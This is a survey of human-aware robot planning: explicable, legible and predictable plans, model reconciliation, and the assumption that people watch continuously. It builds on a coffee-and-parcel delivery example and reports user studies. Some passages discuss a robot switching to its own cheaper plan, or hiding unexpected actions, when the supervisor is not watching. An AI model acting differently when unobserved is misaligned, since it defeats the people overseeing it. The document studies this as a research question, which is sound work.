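# Explicable and legible robot plans when people do not watch all the time

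## Robot planning with a person watching

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. In human-aware planning, a part of that field, a robot chooses its actions with a person's beliefs and expectations in mind. Much of the research concerns robots whose behaviour people can understand without asking for an explanation. Such a robot may take the route a bystander would have guessed, or move early on in a way that reveals its goal, and it often follows a less efficient plan to do so. This benefits people who are watching the robot, and many published methods assume that someone always is.

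### What a planning problem consists of

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write a planning problem as a list of five things, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is in the kitchen" or "the parcel is at reception". A state specifies whether each fact is true or false, and I is the robot's starting state. G is the goal, which usually fixes a few facts and leaves the rest open. For example, the goal may require the coffee to end up on the desk but allow the robot to end up anywhere. A is the set of actions, and C gives each action a cost.

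Every action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Picking up a cup of coffee might require that the robot and the cup are both in the kitchen. Afterwards "the robot has the coffee" is true and "the coffee is on the counter" is false. In symbols, the robot can perform action a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the new state is

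s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(a) those it makes true.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost. Researchers commonly write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and run a general-purpose planner such as Fast Downward on them. The planner's output depends only on the problem description, so if no precondition or cost reflects the chance of a spill, that risk does not affect which plan it returns.

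### A delivery with two possible plans

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) tests its planner on an office delivery robot. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) adapts the setting to study supervision, and that version is the running example from here on. The robot is equally far from the kitchen and the reception desk. The kitchen has brewed coffee, and reception has a parcel that may not be waterproof. An employee wants both. The robot can move and can pick up, put down, stack and unstack objects.

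One plan makes two separate trips. The robot collects the coffee, delivers it on a tray, goes back along a long corridor to reception, collects the parcel and delivers that. Fast Downward gave this plan a cost of 14. In the other plan, the robot collects the coffee, goes on to reception, puts the parcel on the same tray and brings both to the desk at once. This plan has a cost of 10. The units have no fixed meaning, though Sengupta and colleagues suggest thinking of them as fuel. Separate trips add two passages along the corridor, and at the 2 units they assign to each passage, these account for the whole difference of 4. A longer corridor would increase the difference.

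The robot's human supervisor may be one of two people. The first does not object to the shared tray. The second thinks the coffee may spill and ruin the parcel. The robot knows that its supervisor is one of these two people, but does not know which.

| Plan | Cost to the robot | Supervisor who accepts a shared tray | Supervisor who fears a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate trips | 14 | accepts | accepts |
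| One trip, shared tray | 10 | accepts | rejects |

Using the shared tray is the most efficient plan. Making two trips is the safe plan, meaning that every possible supervisor would accept it.

### The robot's model and the human's model of the robot

The second supervisor's view of what the robot can properly do differs from the robot's, and human-aware planning represents this difference with two planning problems. The robot's model describes its actions, their costs, the starting state and the goal. The human's model of the robot is what the person believes about those things, and any part of it may differ from the robot's model.

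A sensible plan can look wrong when the robot's abilities differ from what the person watching expects. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has great trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may be the easiest option, but a person who doesn't know about the trouble will see no reason for it. In a milder example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a self-driving car changes lanes with a sharp, precisely calculated movement, which is optimal given its sensing and steering. The passenger finds it reckless because they assume the car has roughly a human driver's abilities.

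The mismatch does not show who is right. The passenger underrates the car, but the supervisor who fears a spill may know something about coffee that the robot's model leaves out. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) come close to this point in *Explicability?* when they separate what a person expects from what a person prefers. A robot that does not vacuum while an elderly person sleeps may be meeting an expectation or a preference, and they remark that the difference might not matter to the algorithm. It matters much more once the person is out of the room, because an action they don't see can't surprise them but can still cause harm, such as a ruined parcel.

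A robot cannot directly observe what a person believes about it, so it works with an estimate. In a factory or a household, designers can often build the estimate from the accepted way of doing a job. Elsewhere they may have to learn it from people's reactions. The estimate can also go out of date. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that in search and rescue, the robot's model and the person's may start out identical and drift apart as the robot's better sensors pick up things the person has not learned. The robot also cannot plan with the person's model alone, because the plan the person has in mind may use far too many resources or be physically impossible.

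### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

Three properties of plans come up throughout this literature. A plan is explicable if it is close to what the person expects, given their model of the robot. It is legible if its early steps let an observer infer the robot's goal, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal can foresee the remaining steps.

Researchers have not always distinguished between explicability, predictability and legibility. Zhang and colleagues considered legibility in earlier work on robot motion to be analogous to what they called predictability, and Chakraborti and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because the terms had acquired overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. The delivery robot helps to show the differences. Suppose the supervisor knows the goal and expects two trips. Fetching the coffee first or the parcel first would fit that expectation,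 so either plan is explicable, but neither is predictable until the robot moves, because the supervisor cannot tell which it will follow. Now suppose a passer-by knows only that the robot has gone to fetch one item. The robot starts midway between the kitchen and reception, so a first move straight towards the kitchen is legible because it suggests that the item is coffee.

Conversely, a plan can be predictable without being explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which a robot can never turn back. After an odd first move, only one way of finishing may remain, so an onlooker can foresee the rest of the plan even though nobody would have expected it at the outset. All three properties come in degrees, and planners score them. They measure explicability by a plan's distance from the expected one, and legibility by how far the observed steps narrow down the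 possible goals.

A person's role determines what they can do about a strange plan. A supervisor can stop the robot and, according to Sengupta and colleagues, is also responsible for the outcome. An observer only watches. A teammate works alongside the robot and adjusts to it, so if the teammate misreads its first moves, both might go to reception for the same parcel. Chakraborti and colleagues found that all the work they surveyed had a passive observer. When a passive observer looks away, they understand less but the robot is unaffected, which may partly explain why looking away has received so little study.

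### The continuous-watching assumption

Sengupta and colleagues think that earlier work leaves an assumption unstated: planners aim for explicable or legible behaviour because the human is "continuously observing or monitoring" the robot. They cite research on explicable task planning, legible motion and robots that respect social norms. The earlier papers do not discuss what happens when the human is not watching continuously, and Sengupta and colleagues infer that an unobserved robot may switch to whatever plan is optimal in its own model. They also distinguish checking the plan before it starts from watching the execution as it happens, and associate explicable planning with always checking the plan and legible motion with always watching the execution.

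Sengupta and colleagues are interpreting other people's papers, and partly their own group's, since Kambhampati also co-wrote the explicability papers by Zhang and colleagues and Kulkarni and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues choose the plan that minimises its cost plus a weighted distance from what the person anticipates. That sum has no term for whether anyone is looking, so taken literally, it has the robot make the same two trips, at an extra cost of 4, even in an empty building. Sengupta and colleagues argue instead from the purpose of the behaviour. If the robot makes the extra trip for the sake of someone's expectations, the reason for it goes when that person leaves. Their reading seems right about what the earlier methods take for granted, but it doesn't follow that a robot running those methods would in fact deviate when unobserved. To do that, the robot would have to respond to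 being watched.

Newer work still makes this assumption. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, state that the observer tells the goals apart while watching the robot perform its task. By contrast, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2019), in *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*, took as an experimental hypothesis that people tend not to monitor a robot all the time.

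"Continuous watching" means that the person sees every step, watches from the start, pays attention, and gives up nothing to watch. Any one of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a guard with cameras on every room may miss nothing but lose the whole morning to watching. A visitor with time to spare may arrive after the robot has started.

Researchers have done more to relax the condition that the person sees every step than any other condition. Chakraborti and colleagues reported that most existing work treated the plan as completely observable, and noted that when it isn't, a robot could stay explicable by keeping its unexpected actions out of sight. Sreedharan and colleagues give the observer a sensor model, a function that maps each action and the resulting state to a signal. Two different actions may produce the same signal, and the observer then cannot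 tell them apart. This model fits a supervisor whose desk faces reception and who has a wall blocking their view of the kitchen.

Watching from the start matters because people judge a step in light of the steps before it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a person labels a rover's actions one at a time, with the whole history in view. The rover loads a resource, drives to a neighbouring square and then drives straight back. The labeller marks the last move as inexplicable, since the rover seems to be going back and forth for no reason. Someone who walked in just before that move would see a loaded rover driving one square and find nothing strange in it. Arriving late can also make a sensible action look senseless, if the person missed the step that explained it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe settings in which the person cares about the robot's behaviour only after its first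 few steps, but that person may still have seen those steps.

Attention is harder to fit into these models. A person with a clear view of the tray throughout can still miss the parcel going onto it because the phone rang. The sensor model just described does not capture this. Its signal depends only on what the robot does and the resulting state, so the same step always produces the same signal, whether the person is watching the robot or reading. Sengupta and colleagues observe that supervisors and carers often do other things, such as talking on the phone, watching films and sleeping.

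Sengupta and colleagues most directly challenge the last condition, that watching takes no time or effort. The earlier planners weigh the robot's costs against the person's expectations but ignore the time the person spends watching. In Sengupta and colleagues' game between supervisor and robot, watching always takes time and mental effort. The supervisor therefore has a reason to look away, and the shared tray would then save the robot 4.

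## Producing a plan the person expects

If the delivery robot's supervisor expects two trips, meeting that expectation costs the robot 4 more than using the shared tray. Explicable planning weighs the extra cost against the surprise. The designer obtains an estimate of what the person expects and chooses a way to measure how far a plan is from it. The planner then looks for the plan π that minimises

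cost(π) + w · D(π),

where cost(π) is the plan's cost in the robot's model, D(π) is its distance from the nearest plan the person expects, and w is a weight that the designer sets. Zhang and colleagues state the objective in essentially this form. With w = 0, the planner returns the cheapest plan.

Suppose D counts the actions in which a plan differs from the expected one, and the shared-tray plan differs in 6. Two trips score 14 at any weight because their distance is zero, and the shared tray scores 10 + 6w. The scores are equal at w = 2/3. At a weight of 1/2, the shared tray scores 13, so the robot uses it. At a weight of 1, it scores 16, so the robot makes two trips. The weight is the most extra fuel the robot will use to avoid one unexpected action.

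That amount depends on how the designer measures distance. If D ran from 0 to 1 and the shared tray scored 0.4, the choice would flip at a weight of 10 instead of 2/3. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) uses no weight. Its robot picks the lowest-cost plan among those with the smallest distance, so it would make two trips no matter how long the corridor was.

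### How far a plan is from the expected one

A person may expect any of several plans, and the robot only has to come close to one. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define the explicability score of a plan as

E(π) ∝ max −D(π, π′), taken over all expected plans π′.

The maximum selects the nearest expected plan. The score can be any increasing function of −D, so the main decision is what the distance D should compare.

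The action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans:

D = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|.

If two plans use 10 distinct actions between them and share 6, the action distance is 0.4. This distance compares sets of actions, so it ignores order and repetition, which people may notice. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that moves into the next lane and then switches on its indicator. The expected plan has the same actions with the indicator first, so the action distance between the two plans is zero, even though the order makes the car's plan inexplicable.

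The state distance does reflect this difference. It compares the facts that are true after each step of one plan with those true after the same step of the other, using the same ratio, and averages the results over the length of the longer plan. Each step without a counterpart counts as a distance of 1. While the car moves over, the indicator is off in one plan and on in the other, so the distance is positive. A weakness of comparing plans step by step is that one harmless extra action near the start can misalign all the later steps. Kulkarni and colleagues also use a causal-link distance, which compares how actions enable one another. For instance, picking up the cup makes it possible to put it on the tray.

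Another option is to measure distance as the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the best plan, with both costs taken from the human's model. If the supervisor who fears a spill would assign a cost of 14 to two trips and 20 to the shared tray, the shared tray's distance is 6. A plan that has the same cost as the best one in that model has a distance of zero, even if the person had never thought of it. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this measure requires exact knowledge of the person's costs and assumes that the person judges plans by cost alone.

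### Learning expectations from labels

Designers often have no model of the person's beliefs. Zhang and colleagues get by without one, on the assumption that people make sense of a robot by assigning its actions to tasks. In their rover example the tasks are collecting a resource, storing it and making an observation. A person labels each action with the tasks it seems to serve, and leaves the label empty if it seems to serve none. The explicability of a plan with N actions is then

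θ(π) = (number of actions with at least one task label) / N.

A plan scores 0.8 if a person can make sense of 8 out of 10 actions. In its sum, the planner replaces the distance with a function of the labels.

Zhang and colleagues train a conditional random field to score new plans without asking anyone. This statistical model labels a whole sequence of actions together, so one action's label can depend on its neighbours' labels. Its inputs are the actions in the plan and the facts that hold after each one. The robot can use the trained model to choose among ready-made plans or to evaluate a plan while building it. An unfinished plan has no ending to label, so the planner adds a rough completion, which may not be valid, and labels that too.

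They first tested this on a simulated rover in a 4 × 4 grid. The rover had secret extra places to visit, which made it wander for no visible reason. A fixed rule stood in for human labellers and left an action unlabelled if it brought the rover no closer to its known goal. The training set had 1,000 plans with up to three secret stops. On test plans with up to six, the predicted scores were generally 0.5 to 1.5 times the true scores. Despite this wide margin, selecting from 20 candidates by predicted score gave more explicable plans than selecting at random, and the advantage grew as the rover wandered more.

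The study with people used a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy, and so harder for the robot to lift, but looked just like the light ones. In one problem, the least-effort plan left the heavy block in place and put two light ones on top, while the explicable plan moved the heavy block. The researchers trained the model on hand-labelled plans for 23 problems, which they expanded to about 15,000 examples by swapping the blocks' names. Thirteen people recruited on campus then watched videos of two plans for each of 8 new problems. They found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the least-effort plans. On a scale of 1 to 10 for comprehensibility, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 on average and the least-effort plans 6.92. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

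Zhang and colleagues made test problems only for cases where a plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller across ordinary tasks. The only task label was "building tower", so participants only had to judge whether each move helped to build a tower. Many household jobs would need more labels, and more labelled plans to learn them from.

### Computing expectations from a known model

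Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the designer has the human's model of the robot. They treat the optimal plans in that model as the expected plans and compute the action, causal-link and state distances between the robot's plan and the nearest expected plan. They then fit the three distances to people's ratings to find out how much each distance matters. A plan's rating is the share of its actions that people mark as explicable.

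The human's model for a simulated self-driving car came from a questionnaire in which 20 licensed drivers answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes, and 16 wanted it to keep to the centre of its lane otherwise. The modeller turned the majority answers into preconditions, effects and costs, and left out two questions that divided the drivers. The resulting model describes a typical driver, and four of the 20 would disagree with it about keeping to the centre of the lane. A robot with two possible supervisors, one of whom rejects the shared tray, cannot safely plan for the average of the two.

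The drivers also rated 40 plans, with four people rating each plan. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, accounted for about 90% of the variation in these ratings. For the office delivery robot, an expert wrote the human's model, with a penalty for carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. With 40 training examples, the fit was about 75%.

The planner uses the fitted score to guide its search, but it cannot stop at the first plan it finds, because a plan's score may rise and then fall as actions are added. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions are explicable, but the last lowers the score. Their search therefore continues after each solution, up to a limit on plan cost, in case a plan that scored worse partway through scores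 better as a whole.

Ten people rated plans for 13 new driving problems, and the explicable plans scored higher than the most efficient ones in all 13. In six of these problems, the explicable plan was just as efficient. Signalling before a lane change takes the same actions as signalling after it, so the planner only has to choose the more explicable of two equally efficient plans. In the office robot's eight test problems, carrying drinks separately was always less efficient. Nine people still rated the explicable plans higher, and they gave the lowest ratings to plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices. The samples are small, but they suggest that the expert correctly guessed what people would object to.

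### Changing the expectation instead

Rather than make two trips, the robot could tell the supervisor why the shared tray is fine. In this approach, called model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own plan and gives the human corrections to their model until the plan is optimal in that model too. A correction might add or remove a fact about the starting state, a precondition or effect of an action, or a cost. The length of an explanation is the number of corrections in it.

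The planner MEGA, presented by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (2019), chooses the plan and the explanation together. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the human's model once the person has heard the explanation 𝓔. Among all such pairs, MEGA minimises

|𝓔| + α · (cost(π) − C*),

where |𝓔| is the explanation's length and C* is the cost of the robot's cheapest plan. Suppose the parcel is in fact waterproof, and this one correction would reconcile the supervisor to the shared tray. The shared tray then scores 1, for the explanation, and two trips score 4α, for the extra cost. The robot explains itself if α is above 1/4 and otherwise makes two trips. Here α multiplies the robot's extra cost, so a higher α favours the cheaper plan, whereas a higher w in explicable planning favours the expected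 one.

The main example is a robot exploring a damaged building for a commander with an outdated map. Rubble has blocked the route the commander expects, and a collapsed wall has opened another. The robot's optimal plan uses the new opening and needs three corrections to the commander's map, because two passages are now open and one is blocked. The robot can instead clear some rubble and follow a route that makes sense on the old map once the commander knows about one blocked passage. If clearing the rubble adds x to the plan's cost, the robot's choice switches at α = 2/x. Even the most explicable plan needs a correction here, because the route the commander expects no longer exists, so planners that can only imitate expectations cannot handle this case.

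MEGA searches over models by starting from the human's model, making one correction at a time, and solving a planning problem for each version. Because this is slow, Chakraborti and colleagues tested a faster variant, which checks only one optimal plan per model and can therefore miss solutions. On six test problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the human's and robot's models differed in 2 places, and between 53 seconds and about an hour and a half when they differed in 10. Every correction also moves the human's model towards the robot's. If the parcel is not waterproof and the robot's model ignores spills, MEGA's corrections could lead the supervisor to drop a justified worry.

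Chakraborti and colleagues studied the trade-off with 27 people, who played the commander in a mock search-and-reconnaissance task. Each person saw 12 maps with a route drawn on them and judged whether the route was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Participants received $10 plus a bonus based on their score. On half of the maps, the route was optimal for the robot. On the others, it could be optimal on the participant's own map, or a compromise with a shorter explanation.

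| Route shown | Average explanation length | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan optimal on the person's map | none | 16 |

These averages come from different sets of maps, but they give a rough idea of the rates. Based on them, the compromise has the lowest score when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5. Below that range the robot should follow the person's map, and above it the robot should take its optimal route and explain.

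Participants asked for explanations much less often when the route was optimal on their own map, though they still did so about a third of the time. They asked about compromise routes roughly as often as about the robot's optimal routes. Chakraborti and colleagues expected this, since both look suboptimal on the participants' map. The compromise thus shortens the explanation without making people less likely to want one. The evidence is thin, because the comparison uses 54 responses from two maps, and only 12 of them concern compromise routes. Some participants nearly always asked for explanations and others seldom did, which suggests that a single value of α will not suit everyone.

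A designer can sometimes change the surroundings so that people expect the plan the robot will follow. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot waiter that cannot pass between two tables, although customers expect it to. Adding two barriers would lead customers to expect the longer route. The barriers only have to be built once, whereas without them the waiter would look odd on every trip.

### Expectations that change during the plan

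The methods so far assume that the human's model changes only when the robot explains itself, but people also learn from watching the robot act. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a robot fetching valuables from a burning building. The supervisor expects the shortest route, but the robot is sensitive to heat. After seeing the robot avoid a long corridor beside the fire, the supervisor may guess why, and a later detour around another hot passage then seems natural.

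Their method, active explicable planning, starts with a probability for each model the person might hold and updates these probabilities after every action. The score of a plan with T actions is

E(π) = (1/T) · Σₜ Σ_M p(aₜ | M) · bₜ(M),

where bₜ(M) is the probability that the person holds model M at step t. The term p(aₜ | M) is the probability that someone with that model would expect action aₜ next, given the current state. The planner maximises this score minus a weighted cost.

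In an online study, 60 people followed the schedule of a taxi that had to collect four of eight guests. Distant guests paid double. Participants were told it was early morning, so they assumed traffic was light, but it was heavy. Each person saw one of three schedules, one guest at a time, and said after each guest what they thought the traffic was like. The schedule that suited light traffic collected all four distant guests and lost 2.4 units. The most profitable schedule earned 5.2 units, but its mix of near and distant guests left people unsure about the traffic. The active explicable schedule collected one distant guest and then three near ones. It earned 4.2 units, and people came to believe that traffic was heavy.

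This is good evidence that expectations shift as people watch. The evidence that people found the active schedule explicable is weaker, because they reported on traffic and mental workload but did not rate the schedule itself. The active schedule's computed score was 0.143, about halfway between the most profitable schedule (0.123) and the expected one (0.161). People reported less workload with the active schedule than with either of the others, though the difference from the expected one was only marginally significant (p = 0.064).

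### Limiting what the robot gives up

If a weighted sum gives enough weight to the person's expectations, the robot will accept any plan, however bad, to avoid surprising them. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the danger with a robot arm that hands a person a box. The person expects the robot to put the box down close by, next to a cup. If the cup is full of water, which the person may not have noticed, the robot may knock it over and cause an electric shock.

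Their remedy is a bound. They model the task as a Markov decision process, in which actions can have uncertain outcomes and earn rewards. The robot follows a policy, which specifies an action for every state, and a policy's return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The planner maximises the return in the human's model, subject to

return in the robot's model ≥ δ × the best possible return there.

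The designer sets δ between 0 and 1, and the condition must hold from every state. If a completed delivery is worth 100 to the office robot and we ignore the discount on later rewards, the shared tray returns 90 and two trips return 86, or 95.6% as much. A bound of 0.95 allows two trips, and a bound of 0.96 rules them out. If the delivery were worth only 50, two trips would return 90% as much, and both bounds would rule them out. The designer therefore has to choose δ, like the weight, to suit the scale of the rewards.

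Hanni and colleagues ran the method on a physical robot that brought a napkin to a table. The person expected the robot to put the napkin beside the plate, but a vase of water blocked its arm. The robot's best policy left the napkin next to the vase, away from the person. With the bound δ set to 0.85, the robot drove round and put the napkin beside the plate, and with δ = 0.80 it moved the vase out of the way first. In these trials, the bound changed the robot's behaviour as intended. Hanni and colleagues did not ask people to rate the results.

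"Safe" here means that the policy is nearly as good as the robot's best in the robot's own model, not that every possible supervisor would accept it. The return bound assumes that dangerous behaviour has a low return. If the robot's model leaves out spills, the shared-tray plan easily meets the bound and the two-trip plan may not. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) extends the approach to robots that learn from experience. The method is meant to limit danger during learning as well as afterwards, and it replaces the weight with separate limits on task performance and safety. Separate limits are useful because an accident can be unacceptable even if it is too rare to lower the average return by much.

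### Paying for steps that nobody sees

All of these planners score the plan as if the person saw every step, so the shared tray gets its full distance of 6 even while the supervisor is at lunch. Suppose the planner instead counted only the unexpected actions the supervisor sees. If the supervisor saw three of the six, the shared tray would score 10 + 3w, which is the lower score when the weight is below 4/3. If the supervisor saw none, the shared tray would have the lower score at every weight.

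Sreedharan and colleagues define explicability for a person who examines the whole plan, possibly after the robot has finished. They note that a planner could instead score each step as it happens, based on how the person expects the plan to continue. Even this requires knowing in advance which steps the person will judge.

Active explicable planning depends even more on the person watching, because early actions prepare them for later ones. Hanni and Zhang explicitly assume that the human "always observes the robot's actions". A supervisor who missed the robot's first detour in the burning building would have no reason to expect the second. Hanni and Zhang tested their belief update with errors in up to 40% of observations and found that it still moved towards the robot's true model, only more slowly. But a person who is out of the room makes no observations, so their beliefs stay the same.

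The studies also required participants' full attention. Participants labelled every action in a video or a simulation, studied a complete route on a map, or answered a question after each stop. Their answers show how people judge a plan when that is their only task. To penalise only the steps a person will see, a planner would also need an estimate of when that person looks, and none of these methods includes one.

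## Producing a plan that shows its goal early

A plan can be explicable without revealing its goal until the end. If the kitchen and reception were on opposite sides at the far end of a hall, the delivery robot could drive down the middle without surprising a passer-by or revealing which item it was fetching. To compute a legible plan, the designer needs a model of how the observer guesses the goal and a score that rewards early correct guesses. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed such a model and score for robot motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, and much of the later research builds on their formulas.

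### The observer's guess as a calculation

Suppose a robot starts at S and has followed some path to a point Q. The observer knows the possible goals but not which one is the robot's. By Bayes' rule, the probability the observer gives to a goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) · P(G).

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved, and P(path so far | G) is the chance that a robot heading for G would begin this way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give the full derivation in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They weight each path from S to G by its probability, then calculate what share of the total weight belongs to paths that begin with the stretch already seen.

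This requires a view of which paths are probable. Drawing on psychological research into how people interpret actions, they assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, so that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost C. Adding up every possible path is impractical, and they approximate each sum using only the cheapest path in it. If V_G(x) is the cost of the cheapest path from x to G, the result is

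P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) · P(G).

The expression in square brackets is the robot's total cost if it continues from Q to G, minus the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the start. The larger this extra cost, the less probable G becomes. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when goals are compared. The observer's guess therefore depends on where the robot started and where it is now, but not on the steps in between.

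The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole path. For a plan with T steps it is

legibility = Σₜ P(G* | path up to step t) · f(t) / Σₜ f(t),

where f(t) is a weight that gives early steps more influence. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t. They use an integral because an arm moves continuously, but later work such as *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) uses the sum.

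### Right first or up first

Consider a robot at (0,0) on a grid, where each move to a neighbouring square costs 1. Its possible goals are (−2,4) and (2,4), which the observer thinks equally likely, and its true goal is (2,4). Each goal is 6 moves from the start. The observer's probabilities fall exponentially with extra cost at a rate of 1, so

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost of G).

If the robot goes right twice, it reaches (2,0). The true goal is 4 moves away, for a total of 6 and no extra moves. The other goal is 8 moves away, for a total of 10 and 4 extra moves. The observer therefore gives the true goal a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. If the robot instead goes up twice, it reaches (0,2), which is on a shortest path to either goal. Neither goal requires extra moves, so the probability stays at 0.50.

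The table follows three plans to the end. All of them cost 6, and the scores use f(t) = 6 − t.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice, then up | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Up and right by turns, then up | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Up four times, then right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

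With equal weights on all six steps, the first plan would score 0.97 and the last 0.64. The time weighting widens the gap because it gives a low score to a plan that becomes clear only when the robot has almost arrived.

The probability also depends on the rate. At a rate of 1/2, it would be 0.88 after two moves to the right instead of 0.98. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) suggest a low rate for observers who have trouble distinguishing plans of similar cost.

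A robot cannot make some goals clear before it stops. If (0,4) were a third possible goal and the robot were heading there, going straight up would also be an efficient start towards the other two. The probability of the true goal would stay at 1/3 until the robot stopped, and any step to the side would lower it. Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar result for continuous motion, where the most legible path to a goal between two others was the direct one.

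This model assumes continuous watching because its score averages the observer's confidence over every step, as if the observer made a guess at each one. The first steps get most of the weight, and a person who arrives late will miss them. Bayes' rule itself needs only the start and the present position, so a person who looked away for a moment could still make the calculation on looking back. In describing the 2013 formulation, *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) states explicitly that the observer knows the robot's trajectory.

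### When legible motion is not predictable

On the grid, the robot can be more legible without being less predictable, because Dragan and Srinivasa measure predictability by a path's cost alone and all three plans have the same cost. This changes if the robot can move diagonally and cost is the distance travelled. The straight line to (2,4) is then about 4.5 units long, and after 2 units of travel the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.76. Going right first raises that to 0.84 but makes the path 6 units long. This detour is better for an observer who does not know the goal, though one who did would expect the straight line.

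Dragan and Srinivasa compare legibility to handwriting. People write more clearly in a letter than in a diary, where they write out of habit and with minimal effort. A robot that maximises the legibility score makes the extra effort even when nobody is watching, as does a robot that follows an explicable plan.

To generate legible motion, their planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. This bends the path away from the wrong goal, much as animators exaggerate a movement to make it readable, though nobody programmed the exaggeration. With the cost function in their main example, which penalises high speeds, each further adjustment raises the score slightly, so the path can keep bending and become arbitrarily strange.

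The formula permits this because it only compares the goals with each other. A robot that had gone to (10,0), eight squares past its goal's column, would have wasted 16 moves if it was heading for (2,4) and 20 if it was heading for (−2,4). The difference is still 4, so the modelled observer remains 98% sure of the true goal. A real observer would probably suspect a fault. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost and let the planner improve legibility only within that cap.

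Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues address the problem in the observer model by adding the hypothesis that the robot is doing something the person has not thought of. This hypothesis gives every behaviour the same small probability, so it becomes more likely when a path is a poor way to reach any known goal. Their framework also weights each time step separately. A designer could set the weight to zero for steps when nobody is looking, but the framework would still compute the belief at each remaining step as if the person had seen everything before it.

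### What people inferred from the motion

The first study, in 2013, tested whether predictability and legibility differ in practice. Dragan and colleagues recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simple dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. The reach followed either a predictable path or a more legible one.

Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored zero if they were wrong, and if they were right, they scored more for answering earlier. The average score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Other participants imagined the path they expected, drew it, and rated how well the video matched. They rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher than the legible ones on a seven-point scale. Both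 differences were statistically significant, but the effects were small.

The predictable path did not match expectations better for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, each described a different movement and gave a different reason. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The calculation depends on the cost function the observer has in mind, and for an unfamiliar robot there may be no single function that suits everyone.

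A second study tested the cap on cost with the moving dot and collected 297 usable responses. Participants again stopped the video when they knew the goal. The score rose as the cap increased to 40, then stayed about level up to a cap of 320. Most people who saw the strangest paths had answered near the beginning, so their answers could not show whether the middle was clear. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal. People were more confident at a cap of 40 than at 320, and at 320 they were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. So a path that gives an excellent early cue can become confusing later, and a measure based on the earliest correct answer may not detect this.

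In both studies, people watched a slowed-down video from its first frame and, as in the studies of explicable plans, had no other task. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later studies in which legible motion also improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes how methods for generating such motion have since moved from optimising each path towards using reinforcement learning and diffusion models, which learn to generate motion from examples. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses the time-weighted score to define legibility.

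### Showing a user what the robot has understood

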